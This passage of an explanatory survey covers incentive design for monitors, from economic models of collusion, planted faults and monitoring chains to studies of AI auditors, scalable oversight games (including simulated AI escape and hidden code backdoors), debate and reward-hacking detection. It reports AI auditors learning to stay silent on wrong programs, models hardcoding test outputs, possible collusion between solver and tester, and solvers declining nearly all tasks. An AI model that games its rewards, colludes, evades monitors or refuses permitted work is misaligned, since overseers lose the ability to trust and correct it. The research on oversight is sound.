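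In the example used above for Tirole's model, hiding proof of a low cost is worth 10 to the agent, bribes lose 40% of their value, and the principal pays the supervisor 6 for each proof. Suppose instead that whenever the supervisor reports nothing, an external auditor looks again with probability q and discovers any proof that the supervisor hid. The agent now keeps its gain only with probability 1 − q, so its best bribe is worth 6(1 − q) to the supervisor. If exposure costs the supervisor 24, the bribe fails when

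24q ≥ 6(1 − q)

which holds if q is at least 20%. The supervisor reports nothing in three quarters of all cases, so the external auditor works in 15% of them. At 5 per audit, the principal spends 0.75 on average, half of the 1.5 that it would spend on rewards.

A larger penalty for the supervisor lowers the cost of auditing because fewer audits are needed. If exposure costs the supervisor 54, auditing 10% of its empty reports is enough. But Kofman and Lawarree point out that a larger penalty for the agent can backfire, because it raises the bribe the agent is willing to pay. In this example, fining the agent 10 on top of its lost profit would double the value it places on the supervisor's silence.

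The principal also has to carry out the audits it threatens, but it is tempted to skip them because audits rarely find anything when the threat is effective. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal that cannot commit to auditing and find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, however severe the sanctions for fraud.

If no incorruptible auditor is available, two corruptible ones may do. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, let two supervisors learn the truth about the agent and report at the same time. If the reports differ, the supervisor with proof receives a reward and the other a penalty. Suppose that the agent has 10 to spend on bribes, which lose none of their value here, and offers each supervisor 5 to lie. With the reward and the penalty both set at 6, each supervisor faces these payoffs:

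| | Other supervisor tells the truth | Other supervisor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 6 |
| Lie | −1 | 5 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both lied than if they both told the truth. The principal must prevent them from communicating, and collusion becomes more likely if they interact repeatedly.

A second supervisor also costs money, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal can send one only some of the time. Under their assumptions about rewards and penalties, this fails if the principal always tells the supervisors whether they are first or second, or never tells them. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second, without letting the agent know. A second supervisor who knows its position demands a bribe that the agent cannot afford after paying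 the first.

### Planted faults

Even an incorruptible monitor may stop checking once faults become rare. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010), the working paper version of an article published in 2012, proposes a contract that motivates a monitor whose observations are private and costly. As Strulovici (2020) describes it in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, the principal secretly asks the agent to break the rules and then sees whether the monitor reports it. Because the principal arranged the violation, it knows what the monitor should report without having to check.

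Suppose a check costs the monitor 0.1, the agent makes no faults of its own, and the principal plants a fault in 2% of outputs. The monitor earns 6 for flagging a planted fault and loses 0.2 for flagging any other output.

| Monitor's policy | Average payoff per output |
|---|---|
| Pass everything unread | 0 |
| Flag everything unread | 0.120 − 0.196 = −0.076 |
| Check, and flag only faults | 0.120 − 0.100 = 0.020 |

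Honest checking is now the monitor's best policy. If the agent makes a mistake, the monitor cannot tell the real fault from a planted one, so it gains by reporting the fault unless real faults outnumber planted ones by more than 30 to 1.

The fewer faults the principal plants, the larger the reward it must pay for each. The reward must exceed 5 if the principal plants faults in 2% of outputs, and 10 if it plants them in 1%. Because it can never stop planting faults, it can get close to faultless work but never reach it. Economists call this virtual enforcement.

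Strulovici considers the method suitable for repeated tasks such as airport security checks. It requires that violations be easy to fake, that the principal keep its commitments, and that the principal and the agent not collude. Collusion may be hard to rule out in a layered system if an overseer plants the fake violations on the principal's behalf. An overseer that shares in the agent's reward could pass off a real violation as a planted one.

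### Local corruption along a chain

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which every monitor has a new monitor of its own. The paper criticises Hurwicz's circle because each guard indirectly controls the guard who checks it. A straight chain avoids this problem but has another.

The chain starts with a possible crime. Monitor 1 can investigate at a cost, and if there was a crime, it finds evidence with probability s. It then either accuses the suspect, with or without evidence, or reports that it found nothing, which ends the process. After an accusation, monitor 2 can investigate whether monitor 1 had evidence. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of inventing the charge, monitor 3 can investigate monitor 2, and so on. Monitor n receives a reward R(n) for making an accusation and pays a fine P(n) if monitor n + 1 accuses it.

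A monitor that discovers wrongdoing can offer to hide it in return for money. Only neighbours in the chain can make such deals. To prevent them, the reward for exposing monitor n must be at least as large as the fine that monitor n would pay to avoid:

R(n + 1) ≥ P(n)

The fine must also be large enough to stop monitor n from making accusations without investigating. If monitor n + 1 always investigates honestly, this requires

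s × P(n) ≥ R(n)

Together, the two conditions give R(n + 1) ≥ R(n)/s. If investigations succeed 80% of the time (s = 0.8), each reward must be at least 1.25 times the one before. A first reward of 100 must grow to at least about 930 after ten more rounds and 8,700 after twenty.

Rewards can grow more slowly if some monitors accuse blindly, but Strulovici proves that the rewards must still increase without limit. With a limited budget, some monitor will eventually have no reason to be honest. The monitor before it then faces no honest investigation, so it has no reason to be honest either. The same reasoning applies back to monitor 1, so if all the monitors are purely selfish, none of them investigates truthfully.

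The proof assumes that investigations sometimes fail. In an extension, monitors that accuse nobody also face investigation. The result then holds if the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting idleness or a cover-up add up to less than 100%. If each chance were 60%, the proof would not apply, but the monitors might still be dishonest.

In an earlier paper on a sequence of investigators, without bribes, Strulovici notes that one later investigator known to be truthful gives all the earlier ones a reason to be honest. Even a small probability p that the later investigator is truthful may be enough if rewards and fines are large, on the order of 1/p.

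The same paper shows that incentives for honesty depend on whether checking uses up the evidence. A laboratory that tests an athlete's last blood sample can report anything, because nobody can contradict it. The laboratory that tested the previous sample then has no reason to expect a truthful report that would expose it, so it can also report anything. A mathematical proof, by contrast, can be checked any number of times. When evidence lasts like this, suitable rewards can make even selfish investigators honest.

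### Shared tasks in a tree

*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) studies overseers who can redo the work they check. The workers are online and classify items or grade homework. To achieve an error rate of e on a task, a worker has to spend effort f(e), which increases as e decreases. If a supervisor checks the workers directly, the number of workers it has to check grows in proportion to the workforce.

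The proposed alternative is a tree with a truthful supervisor at the top. The supervisor redoes one task from each of k workers. Each of those workers shares one task with each of k workers on the next level, and so on. Workers pay a penalty C if their answer to the shared task differs from the answer given above them, but they don't know which task is shared. To keep everyone's error rate below a target ε, the penalty must satisfy

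C ≥ k × |f′(ε)| / (1 − 2ε)

where |f′(ε)| is the rate at which effort increases as the error rate falls below the target. The depth of the tree does not appear in the formula.

Suppose every worker has five yes-or-no tasks, an error rate of e requires effort of 0.01/e per task, and the target error rate is 10%. The formula gives a penalty of 6.25. Below a supervisor who makes no mistakes, workers on the first level choose an error rate of 8.9%. Their mistakes make the penalty slightly less reliable for the next level, which chooses 9.9%. The third level chooses 9.98%, and further levels approach 10% without exceeding it. A tree with four levels has 780 workers, and the supervisor still does only five tasks. If the supervisor checked workers directly with the same penalty, they would have to check more than 624 of them.

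Workers need to know their own level. Otherwise there is another equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same answer to every task without looking at it. In the example, only five of the 780 workers are directly below the supervisor, so a worker who gives that answer will probably be checked by an overseer who gives it too. But workers who know that they are on the first level expect a truthful check and answer carefully. Workers on the second level then have a reason to answer carefully too, and so on down the tree. The scheme still works with some less able workers if the workforce is good enough on average.

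The tree and Strulovici's chain lead to opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions:

| | Chain of monitors | Tree of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the hierarchy | None, since each monitor has another above it | A truthful supervisor |
| What the overseer checks | Whether the monitor below had evidence for its accusation | The same task, done again |
| Side deals | Neighbours can trade silence for money | None |
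| Size of rewards or penalties | Grows without limit | The same at every level |

Side deals would also damage the tree. If a worker and its overseer agreed on an answer to their shared task, both could avoid the effort of doing it properly, and the overseer would run only a one-in-five risk that its own overseer had picked that task. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore see an advantage in not telling workers who is above and below them.

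### Why the cheapest robust contract is a chain

Colleagues who work on related problems can often judge one another better than their manager can, as when software engineers review each other's code. But they acquire this knowledge by doing their own work, so a colleague who shirks is also a poor monitor. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies how a principal should pay such a team.

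Each task is a point on a line from 0 to 1 and has a hidden answer, A or B. Along the line, the answer stays the same until a random shock redraws it with even odds. Shocks arrive at a rate λ, so two tasks at a distance d have the same answer with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−λd)

The answer to one task is a good guide to nearby tasks but little better than chance for distant ones.

The principal knows the answer at point 0. Each agent can make an effort at cost c, and if it does, it learns and reports the answer to its own task. If it shirks, its report is unpredictable and unrelated to the truth. The principal sees only the reports and cannot pay negative wages. It can motivate an agent by paying a bonus if the agent's report matches another report.

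Such a bonus works only if the other report is informative. An agent that expects its checker to guess gains nothing from effort. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore require effort by everyone to be the only *rationalisable* outcome. To test a contract, one deletes every choice that is worse for an agent than some alternative, whatever the others do, and repeats this with the remaining choices until there are none left to delete. The contract is robust if only effort remains.

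At the start, no agent can count on another's effort, so the principal must use its own answer to motivate a first agent. Once shirking is ruled out for that agent, the principal can use that agent's report to motivate the next. This order creates a hierarchy in which each agent ranks above those whose shirking is ruled out later.

In the cheapest robust contract, an agent's pay never depends on reports from the agents below it. A robust contract must make each agent willing to work even if everyone below it shirks and sends arbitrary reports. If an agent's wage varies with those reports, the principal can instead pay the lowest wage that the contract would give for each combination of the agent's own report and the reports from above, whatever the lower agents report. The agent still prefers to work, and the wage bill is no higher.

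Suppose agent 1 is at 0.5 and agent 2 is at 1, with λ = 2 and c = 1. If agent 1 works, its report matches the principal's answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% if it guesses. The bonus must be just above 5.44 for this difference to cover the cost of effort. Since agent 1 receives the bonus 68% of the time, the bonus costs the principal 3.72 on average. For any distance d between an agent and its checker, the bonus is 2c × e^(λd) and the average cost is c(1 + e^(λd)).

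The principal could check agent 2 in the same way, but over a distance of 1, effort raises the chance of a match only from 50% to 57%, so the average cost would be 8.39. If the principal compares agent 2's report with agent 1's instead, the distance is 0.5 and the cost is again 3.72. The principal could also motivate agent 2 first, at a cost of 8.39, and then pay agent 1 only if its report matches both the principal's answer and agent 2's report.

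| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal checks both agents | 3.72 | 8.39 | 12.11 |
| Principal checks agent 2, then both check agent 1 | 2.54 | 8.39 | 10.93 |
| Principal checks agent 1, who checks agent 2 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 7.44 |

Ichihashi and colleagues prove that a chain is the cheapest robust arrangement for any number of agents in any positions. Its total cost is the sum of c(1 + e^(λd)) over all agents, where d is now each agent's distance from the one directly above it. Four agents placed a quarter apart would cost 2.65 each, or 10.59 in total, compared with 20.24 if the principal checked all four directly. As in the tree, depth does no harm if the top is reliable and every link is strong enough.

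Shao and colleagues' proof-checking system follows the same rule, since no layer earns its reward from a report by a layer below.

### The cost of ignoring reports from below

Agent 2's report contains information about agent 1's work that the chain does not use. If effort only had to be one possible equilibrium, rather than the only one, the principal could pay agent 1 when its report matches both the principal's answer and agent 2's report, while still checking agent 2 against agent 1. The average payment to agent 1 would fall from 3.72 to 2.54, and the total from 7.44 to 6.26, or 16%.

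Each agent's pay now depends on the other's report, so if both are guessing, neither has a reason to start working. Agent 2 would match agent 1's guess half the time with or without effort, so effort gains it nothing. Effort would raise agent 1's chance of a bonus from 25% to 34%, but that increase is worth 0.5 and the effort costs 1. The principal pays an average of 4.08 for the two guesses.

A principal might still choose the cheaper contract if it is confident that the agents expect each other to work, as it might be with a long-established team. It would have less reason for such confidence with two AI models whose reports are unreliable when training begins, because they start close to the outcome in which both guess. If careful checking also lowers their reward, for instance through a penalty on long reasoning, training might never move them away from that outcome. Hurwicz's circle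 of guards has the same weakness. Without a reliable report from outside the circle, there is no first guard whose honesty could motivate the others.

Robust pay also affects which tasks the principal assigns. Spacing the tasks closely makes the contract cheaper, but agents on neighbouring tasks then learn much the same thing. In one example with four agents, the best spacing would be 0.222 if effort could be taken for granted, which would put the last agent at 0.89. Including the cost of the robust contract reduces the spacing to 0.157 and puts the last agent at 0.63. As a result, the principal knows less about the tasks furthest from its own expertise.

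Secret assignments can reduce this cost. The principal usually spreads the agents across different tasks, but with a small probability it gives some of them the same or closely related tasks and offers large bonuses for agreement. Each agent knows only its own task, so it can never rule out that another agent knows enough to check its work. As overlaps become rarer and the bonuses larger, the principal's costs approach the minimum of 2c per agent, with almost no loss of information.

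The model does not include side deals, and the chain is vulnerable to them. In the two-agent example, agent 1 could tell agent 2 what it is going to report. Agent 2 could then copy the answer and earn 5.44 every time without working. If it did the work itself, it would earn 2.72 on average after the cost of effort. Agent 1 would lose nothing by helping, so even a tiny bribe would be enough to persuade it.

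### Nested oversight in games between AI models

The economic models take an overseer's ability to detect faults as given. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this ability depends on the difference in strength between two AI models. They had language models play four games in two opposing roles, a "Guard" that tries to catch misconduct and a "Houdini" that tries to get away with it:

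- In Mafia, five villagers, the Guards, try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, the Guard tries to stop it, and another model narrates and decides the outcome.

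From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. They then estimated how both ratings change with a model's general strength, using its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

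In the Debate game, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the Backdoor Code game, general strength helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a model that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With a total gap of 400 points in general strength and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate result is weaker than it looks because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time.

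Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the nested results from them, assuming the steps are independent. They note that dependencies between steps could make errors better or worse.

These figures measure capability, not incentives. The prompts told every Guard to catch the Houdini, and no Guard's reward depended on what another layer reported. The study also left out collusion between debaters, which it describes as a risk with advanced models. A real hierarchy could lose reliability both when an overseer misses a fault and when it finds one but has a reason not to report it.

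If the two losses are independent, one can multiply the chance that a Guard succeeds by the chance that it reports truthfully, and then multiply the results for all steps. Suppose that the final model is 1,200 points stronger than the first Guard, and that Guards have a 600-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general strength. Each extra point of general strength adds one point to both ratings. Overall success is then:

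| Steps | All Guards report truthfully | 5% leakage per step | 10% leakage per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 42.3% | **34.1%** |
| 5 | 55.3% | **42.8%** | 32.6% |
| 7 | **56.6%** | 39.5% | 27.0% |

Adding steps makes each Guard's task easier by narrowing the gap at each step, but every step also adds an opportunity for leakage. The best number of steps is seven without leakage, five if each step loses 5%, and four if each step loses 10%.

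In practice, the two losses are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that detects less is also harder to motivate. In the example with planted faults, a monitor that notices only half of them needs a reward of more than 10, instead of 5, to make checking worthwhile. In Strulovici's chain, if the next monitor always investigates honestly, rewards have to grow by a quarter at every step when investigations succeed 80% of the time, but double at every step when they succeed 50% of the time. A wide gap in capability can therefore increase leakage as well as honest error.

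## Experiments that train an auditor together with the model it audits

Engels and colleagues did not train the models during their games. Developers can also train an auditor and the model it audits at the same time, so that each adapts to the other. Agarwal and colleagues study this with one auditor and one agent, which they call the solver. They start from the *inspection game*, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection.

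### The inspection game

The solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align, and the auditor audits it with probability p_audit. In the simplest version, an audit always reveals the truth.

- The solver receives r_A, unless an audit exposes a misaligned answer, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. Every misaligned answer also brings it an extra gain, Ω. This stands for anything else in training that favours such answers, for instance human raters who prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance.
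- The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer and loses r_fp for auditing an aligned one. Each audit also costs it r_audit.

The solver's margin is what it gains by giving an aligned answer instead of a misaligned one. The auditor's margin is what it gains by auditing instead of doing nothing.

solver's margin = p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

auditor's margin = r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp)

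Suppose that r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.1, r_fp is 0.5, Ω is 0.3 and the penalty gap, r_A − r_M, is 1. The auditor's margin is then 0.9 − 1.5 × p_align, so auditing pays as long as fewer than 60% of answers are aligned. The solver's margin is p_audit − 0.3, so alignment pays as long as the auditor checks more than 30% of answers. Neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone only when both margins are zero:

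p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 60%

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 30%

This is a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

If the penalty gap doubles to 2, the auditor at first still checks 30% of answers, so the solver gains by becoming more aligned. Once more than 60% of answers are aligned, the auditor does better by auditing less. The solver becomes indifferent again when the auditor checks only 15% of answers. The auditor's margin does not depend on the penalty, so the auditor is still indifferent when 60% of answers are aligned. The larger penalty therefore halves the auditing but leaves alignment unchanged, so more misaligned answers escape an audit.

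| Rewards | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 60% | 30% | 28% |
| Penalty gap raised to 2 | 60% | 15% | 34% |
| r_catch raised to 2 | 76% | 30% | 17% |
| r_fp raised to 1 | 45% | 30% | 39% |

Paying the auditor more for catches improves the solver's conduct, but in equilibrium the auditor checks no more than before. Agarwal and colleagues do not present the formulas as new. Earlier writers on inspection games called the first result the paradox of penalties.

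### Why training may not settle at the equilibrium

Models in training do not calculate an equilibrium. They move gradually in whichever direction currently brings more reward, and in this game those directions form a loop. With the original values:

| Aligned | Audited | Solver's margin | Auditor's margin | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | +0.2 | −0.3 | Alignment rises, auditing falls |
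| 80% | 10% | −0.2 | −0.3 | Alignment falls, auditing falls |
| 40% | 10% | −0.2 | +0.3 | Alignment falls, auditing rises |
| 40% | 50% | +0.2 | +0.3 | Alignment rises, auditing rises |

The principal wants every answer to be aligned and none to need an audit, but that state cannot last under fixed rewards. An auditor that finds nothing wrong stops checking, and the solver then gains Ω from each misaligned answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. Because the models adapt slowly, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the models near the desired state, even though that state is not an equilibrium.

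Unreliable verdicts make deterrence harder. Suppose a judge condemns 80% of the misaligned answers that are audited and 20% of the aligned ones. An audit then lowers a misaligned answer's expected reward by only 0.6 more than an aligned one's, so the auditor has to check 50% of answers instead of 30% to deter the solver.

A very large r_catch has its own drawback in this noisy version. If the judge condemns 10% of answers even when the solver always tries to be aligned, an auditor with r_catch above 5.5 maximizes its reward by auditing everything. Some of the condemned answers are real slips by the solver and others are the judge's mistakes, but the auditor gets the same reward for both.

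### A coding model and its auditor

To test the idea on language models, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters, as a solver and an auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either wrote one short test intended to fail if the program had a bug or stayed silent. The researchers ran every program against the problem's official tests, so they always knew whether it was correct.

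Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps while the solver stayed fixed. The researchers scored the pair with a separate measure of what the principal wants: 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that it catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that goes uncaught.

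The experiments compared three ways of setting the training rewards. The "fixed-binary" scheme gave the solver a reward of 1 for a correct program, and the auditor 1 for catching a wrong program or for not objecting to a correct one, with no penalties. The "fixed-default" scheme used a more detailed table of rewards and penalties. In the adaptive scheme, a controller chose one of eight reward tables before each round. It favoured tables that had recently produced a high value for the principal but kept trying the others.

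The fixed-default scheme produced the 99.7% rate of silence mentioned earlier, at a check after 46 rounds. The auditor's rewards were as follows:

| What the auditor does | Program is correct | Program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | +0.05 | 0 |
| Writes a test that the program passes | 0 | −0.15 |
| Writes a test that the program fails | Usually −1 | +1 |
| Produces an invalid test | −2 | −2 |

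The solver's progress, which Agarwal and colleagues give as the reason for this silence, can explain only part of it. About 60% of the solver's answers on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end of training, so a competent auditor would have had many errors to catch.

The reward table may matter more. The auditor receives no penalty for staying silent about a wrong program, but one invalid test cancels the reward for two catches. If a third of its tests were invalid, its average reward on wrong programs would be zero even if all its other tests found a bug. An auditor that writes unreliable tests therefore does better by staying silent, even when most programs are wrong. The same paper suggests penalizing silence by sending a random share of unflagged answers to a judge.

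### What adaptive rewards changed

The share of wrong answers on the held-out tasks fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with adaptive rewards. The share ended at 60.8% under the fixed-binary scheme, 59.8% under the fixed-default scheme, and 62.2% when the researchers trained the solver without an auditor.

Most of the fall seems to come from the solver declining more often rather than writing better programs. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every held-out task, 58% of its programs failed, not much below the 61.9% of wrong answers at the start. The solver was good at choosing when to decline, which is a useful skill. On the tasks it would normally have refused, 86% of its forced answers failed.

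Training can easily reduce a solver's wrong answers in a useless way, by teaching it to decline almost every task. In a run without an auditor, the researchers gave the solver a reward of 0.1 for declining, and it declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks. Wrong answers fell to 1% of tasks, and correct answers fell to 1.5%.

The adaptively trained solver remained cautious on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. It gave wrong answers to 56.75% of 400 tasks, compared with 84% for the fixed-binary solver. But the principal's value was lower than with any of the fixed-binary pair, the solver trained alone or the original model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver declining unfamiliar problems too often.

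The principal's own scale contributes to this result, because it makes a wrong answer that the auditor catches worth five times as much as a refusal. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of wrong programs, a solver that is certain to fail scores better by trying than by refusing. Whether that is sensible depends on how much trouble a caught error causes in practice.

The evidence for adaptation itself is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The controller did not converge on one table. It used each of the eight in 8 to 11 of the 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value all lay between 0.260 and 0.278. Two of the tables penalised the auditor for staying silent about a wrong program, which neither fixed scheme did, and two rewarded the solver more for declining. The improvement might therefore come from these particular tables, or from rotating among tables. A run that switched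 tables at random and another that kept a penalty for silence throughout would help separate these explanations.

The auditor also gained little from long training. The researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the adaptive run and measured the principal's value for each pair. Solvers improved almost throughout the run, but auditors peaked at round 22, with an average of 0.197, and ended at 0.173. The final solver scored 0.286 with the auditor from round 22 and 0.213 with its own. Differences of this size could be noise, because each main result comes from a single training run.

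In another test, the solver revised its program after receiving the auditor's objections. The fixed-binary pair repaired 15 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones, while the adaptive pair repaired 10 and broke 13. Better rewards for the joint outcome did not make the auditor's criticism more useful.

### The same game with people

Researchers have tested the inspection game on people in the laboratory for longer. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes sessions with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Each person made 30 decisions, 15 with a mild punishment and 15 with a severe one, and met new partners every round.

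A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a detected theft was either 6 or 25. False accusations were impossible, so r_fp is zero and the equilibrium is simple:

share of thefts = cost of inspecting / reward for a catch = 5/10 = 50%

share of inspections = gain from theft / punishment = 5/6 or 5/25, which is 83% or 20%

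In theory, then, the severe punishment should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% without affecting theft. It reduced both, and had a stronger effect on theft. Inspectors still checked more than 20% of the time when punishment was severe, so stealing was not worthwhile and people stole less than predicted. When punishment was mild, they inspected less than 83% of the time, and people stole more.

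*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern, apparently from the same sessions, and finds that people learn slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players whose learning or decisions were partly random. They conclude that punishment deters people because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment that divided 200 participants into citizens and inspectors and varied the inspectors' pay. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft and led to more inspections. The theory predicts only the drop in theft.

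| What the experimenter increased | Predicted misconduct | Observed misconduct | Predicted inspection | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | No change | Fell | Falls | Fell |
| Inspectors' reward | Falls | Fell | No change | Rose |

A player's incentives thus affect the other player's behaviour, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, they also affect the player's own.

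*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) adds a further test by introducing fines and bonuses to the game. Theory predicts that fines for breaking the rules deter violations, while bonuses for obeying them encourage violations. These predictions make sense if the inspecting authority keeps the fines and pays the bonuses. A fine then works like a higher r_catch, and a bonus works like a higher r_fp because it makes inspecting an honest person more expensive. In the experiment, fines did deter violations. In a repeated game between an employer and an employee, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues found that rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally well when the employer could use them only after an inspection.

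These results suggest that in AI training, a higher reward for catches should both deter the solver and keep the auditor watchful. A harsher penalty for the solver is riskier. In the human experiments, harsher punishment improved people's behavior but also made their inspectors less watchful, and participants had only 15 rounds to adapt to each punishment. Agarwal and colleagues trained their two models for 12,000 steps in total, which leaves far more time for the auditor to become less watchful.

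### Auditors that cannot gain by staying silent

The fixed-default auditor could escape its penalties by saying nothing. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, removed that option. They trained one model to write programs and another to write tests, and the tester had to produce exactly five tests for every program. For a problem with no record of earlier failures, its reward was

½ × (share of tests that are valid) + ½ × (share of valid tests that the program fails)

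A tester that writes five valid tests receives 0.5 even if they are all trivial, and 0.7 if the program fails two of them. As programs improve, the reward for failed tests shrinks, but the tester gains nothing by trying less hard. Wang and colleagues also keep a list of the tests that earlier programs failed. When such a list exists, the tester receives a higher reward if its new tests are harder for the program than the old ones.

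The design uses two models to prevent collusion. Some earlier systems trained a single model to write both the programs and the tests. If such a model can see its program while it writes the tests, it can write trivial ones, because the reward it gains when the program passes makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. In Tirole's terms, a side payment loses none of its value when the same model receives both rewards. Developers can prevent this by hiding the program from the tester, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to that program. With separate models and opposing rewards, the tester can read the program and has no reason to write easy tests.

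After this training, a tester with 3 billion parameters scored 15.29 on one measure of test writing, slightly higher than the 14.72 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model without this training. The method needs a known correct solution for each problem, which Wang and colleagues use to discard invalid tests and correct wrong expected answers. Without one, a tester could earn its reward by writing tests that expect the wrong output from a correct program.

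An auditor rewarded for each fault it finds may report the same easy fault repeatedly. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor to pose as a customer of an AI flight-booking assistant and provoke it into breaking any of 20 company policies, such as the requirement to ask for confirmation before a payment. They warn that a reward that only counts violations trains the auditor to set off the violation detectors as often as possible.

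The auditor earns full credit for the first violation of a policy in a conversation, half credit for the second and nothing after that. Ten violations of a policy with a severity weight of 1 therefore earn 1.5 instead of 10. The auditor also earns credit for violations that have been rare so far, and loses some if its messages don't sound like those of a real customer.

Over 50 test conversations, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 policies, while a much larger untrained model exposed 7. The trained auditors still often found the same violations again. In one of the runs that reached 12, three easily triggered policies accounted for 79% of recorded violations. The booking assistant did not learn during the experiment, so the auditor did not face the decline in faults that makes auditing not worthwhile in the inspection game.

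*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains its auditor on labelled examples, without any reward. The auditor is a small classifier that uses a reward model's internal activity to tell good answers from reward hacking. Only its opponent, the "Hacker", learns by reinforcement. The Hacker receives a higher reward when the reward model scores its answer highly and the auditor classifies it as genuine.

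The auditor has no incentive to stop checking, because it is neither penalised for checking nor rewarded for staying silent. It can still fall behind the Hacker or forget what it has learned. After a warm-up period, the researchers update it only while the Hacker is fooling it on average, and they keep a store of up to 1,000 past answers that it failed to recognise as reward hacking. They later used the finished auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a new model. With the full method, that model cheated on 18.4% of coding tasks, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. The cheating rate was 25.5% without the warm-up and 25.0% with a store a quarter of the size.

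Ordinary training against the same reward model led to cheating on 56.9% of tasks, so the auditor prevented most of it. But the model had cheated on only 3.8% before any reinforcement learning. The auditor was frozen during this last stage because a new model was assumed to put less pressure on it than the Hacker had. It therefore could not learn from any cheating it missed.

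## Experiments that reward a critic for persuading a judge

Agarwal and colleagues had official tests that showed which programs were wrong, so they could reward their auditor for catching real errors. Many tasks have no such tests, so developers who train a critic need another source of reward, such as the verdict of the judge that reads the criticism. The critic is then a monitor rewarded by the layer above it, and its reward rises when the judge rejects the solver's work, whether or not the work is faulty.

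Debate is designed to set the critic's reward against the solver's. The solver receives r, the share of the judge's votes for its answer, and the critic receives 1 − r, so the models cannot both gain by misreporting together. The critic also has a reason to keep looking for faults, unlike an auditor that can avoid penalties by staying silent.

But the same rule rewards false alarms. Suppose a solution is correct, and the judge rejects it 5% of the time if the critic confirms it and 20% of the time if the critic invents an objection. Inventing the objection raises the critic's average reward from 0.05 to 0.20. Honest confirmation would earn a higher reward only if false objections made the judge more likely to approve the solution.

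### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, models that learn to win should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

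In one example, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each model picks the point most likely to defeat the other, so the judge doesn't need a list of everything that matters about the two places.

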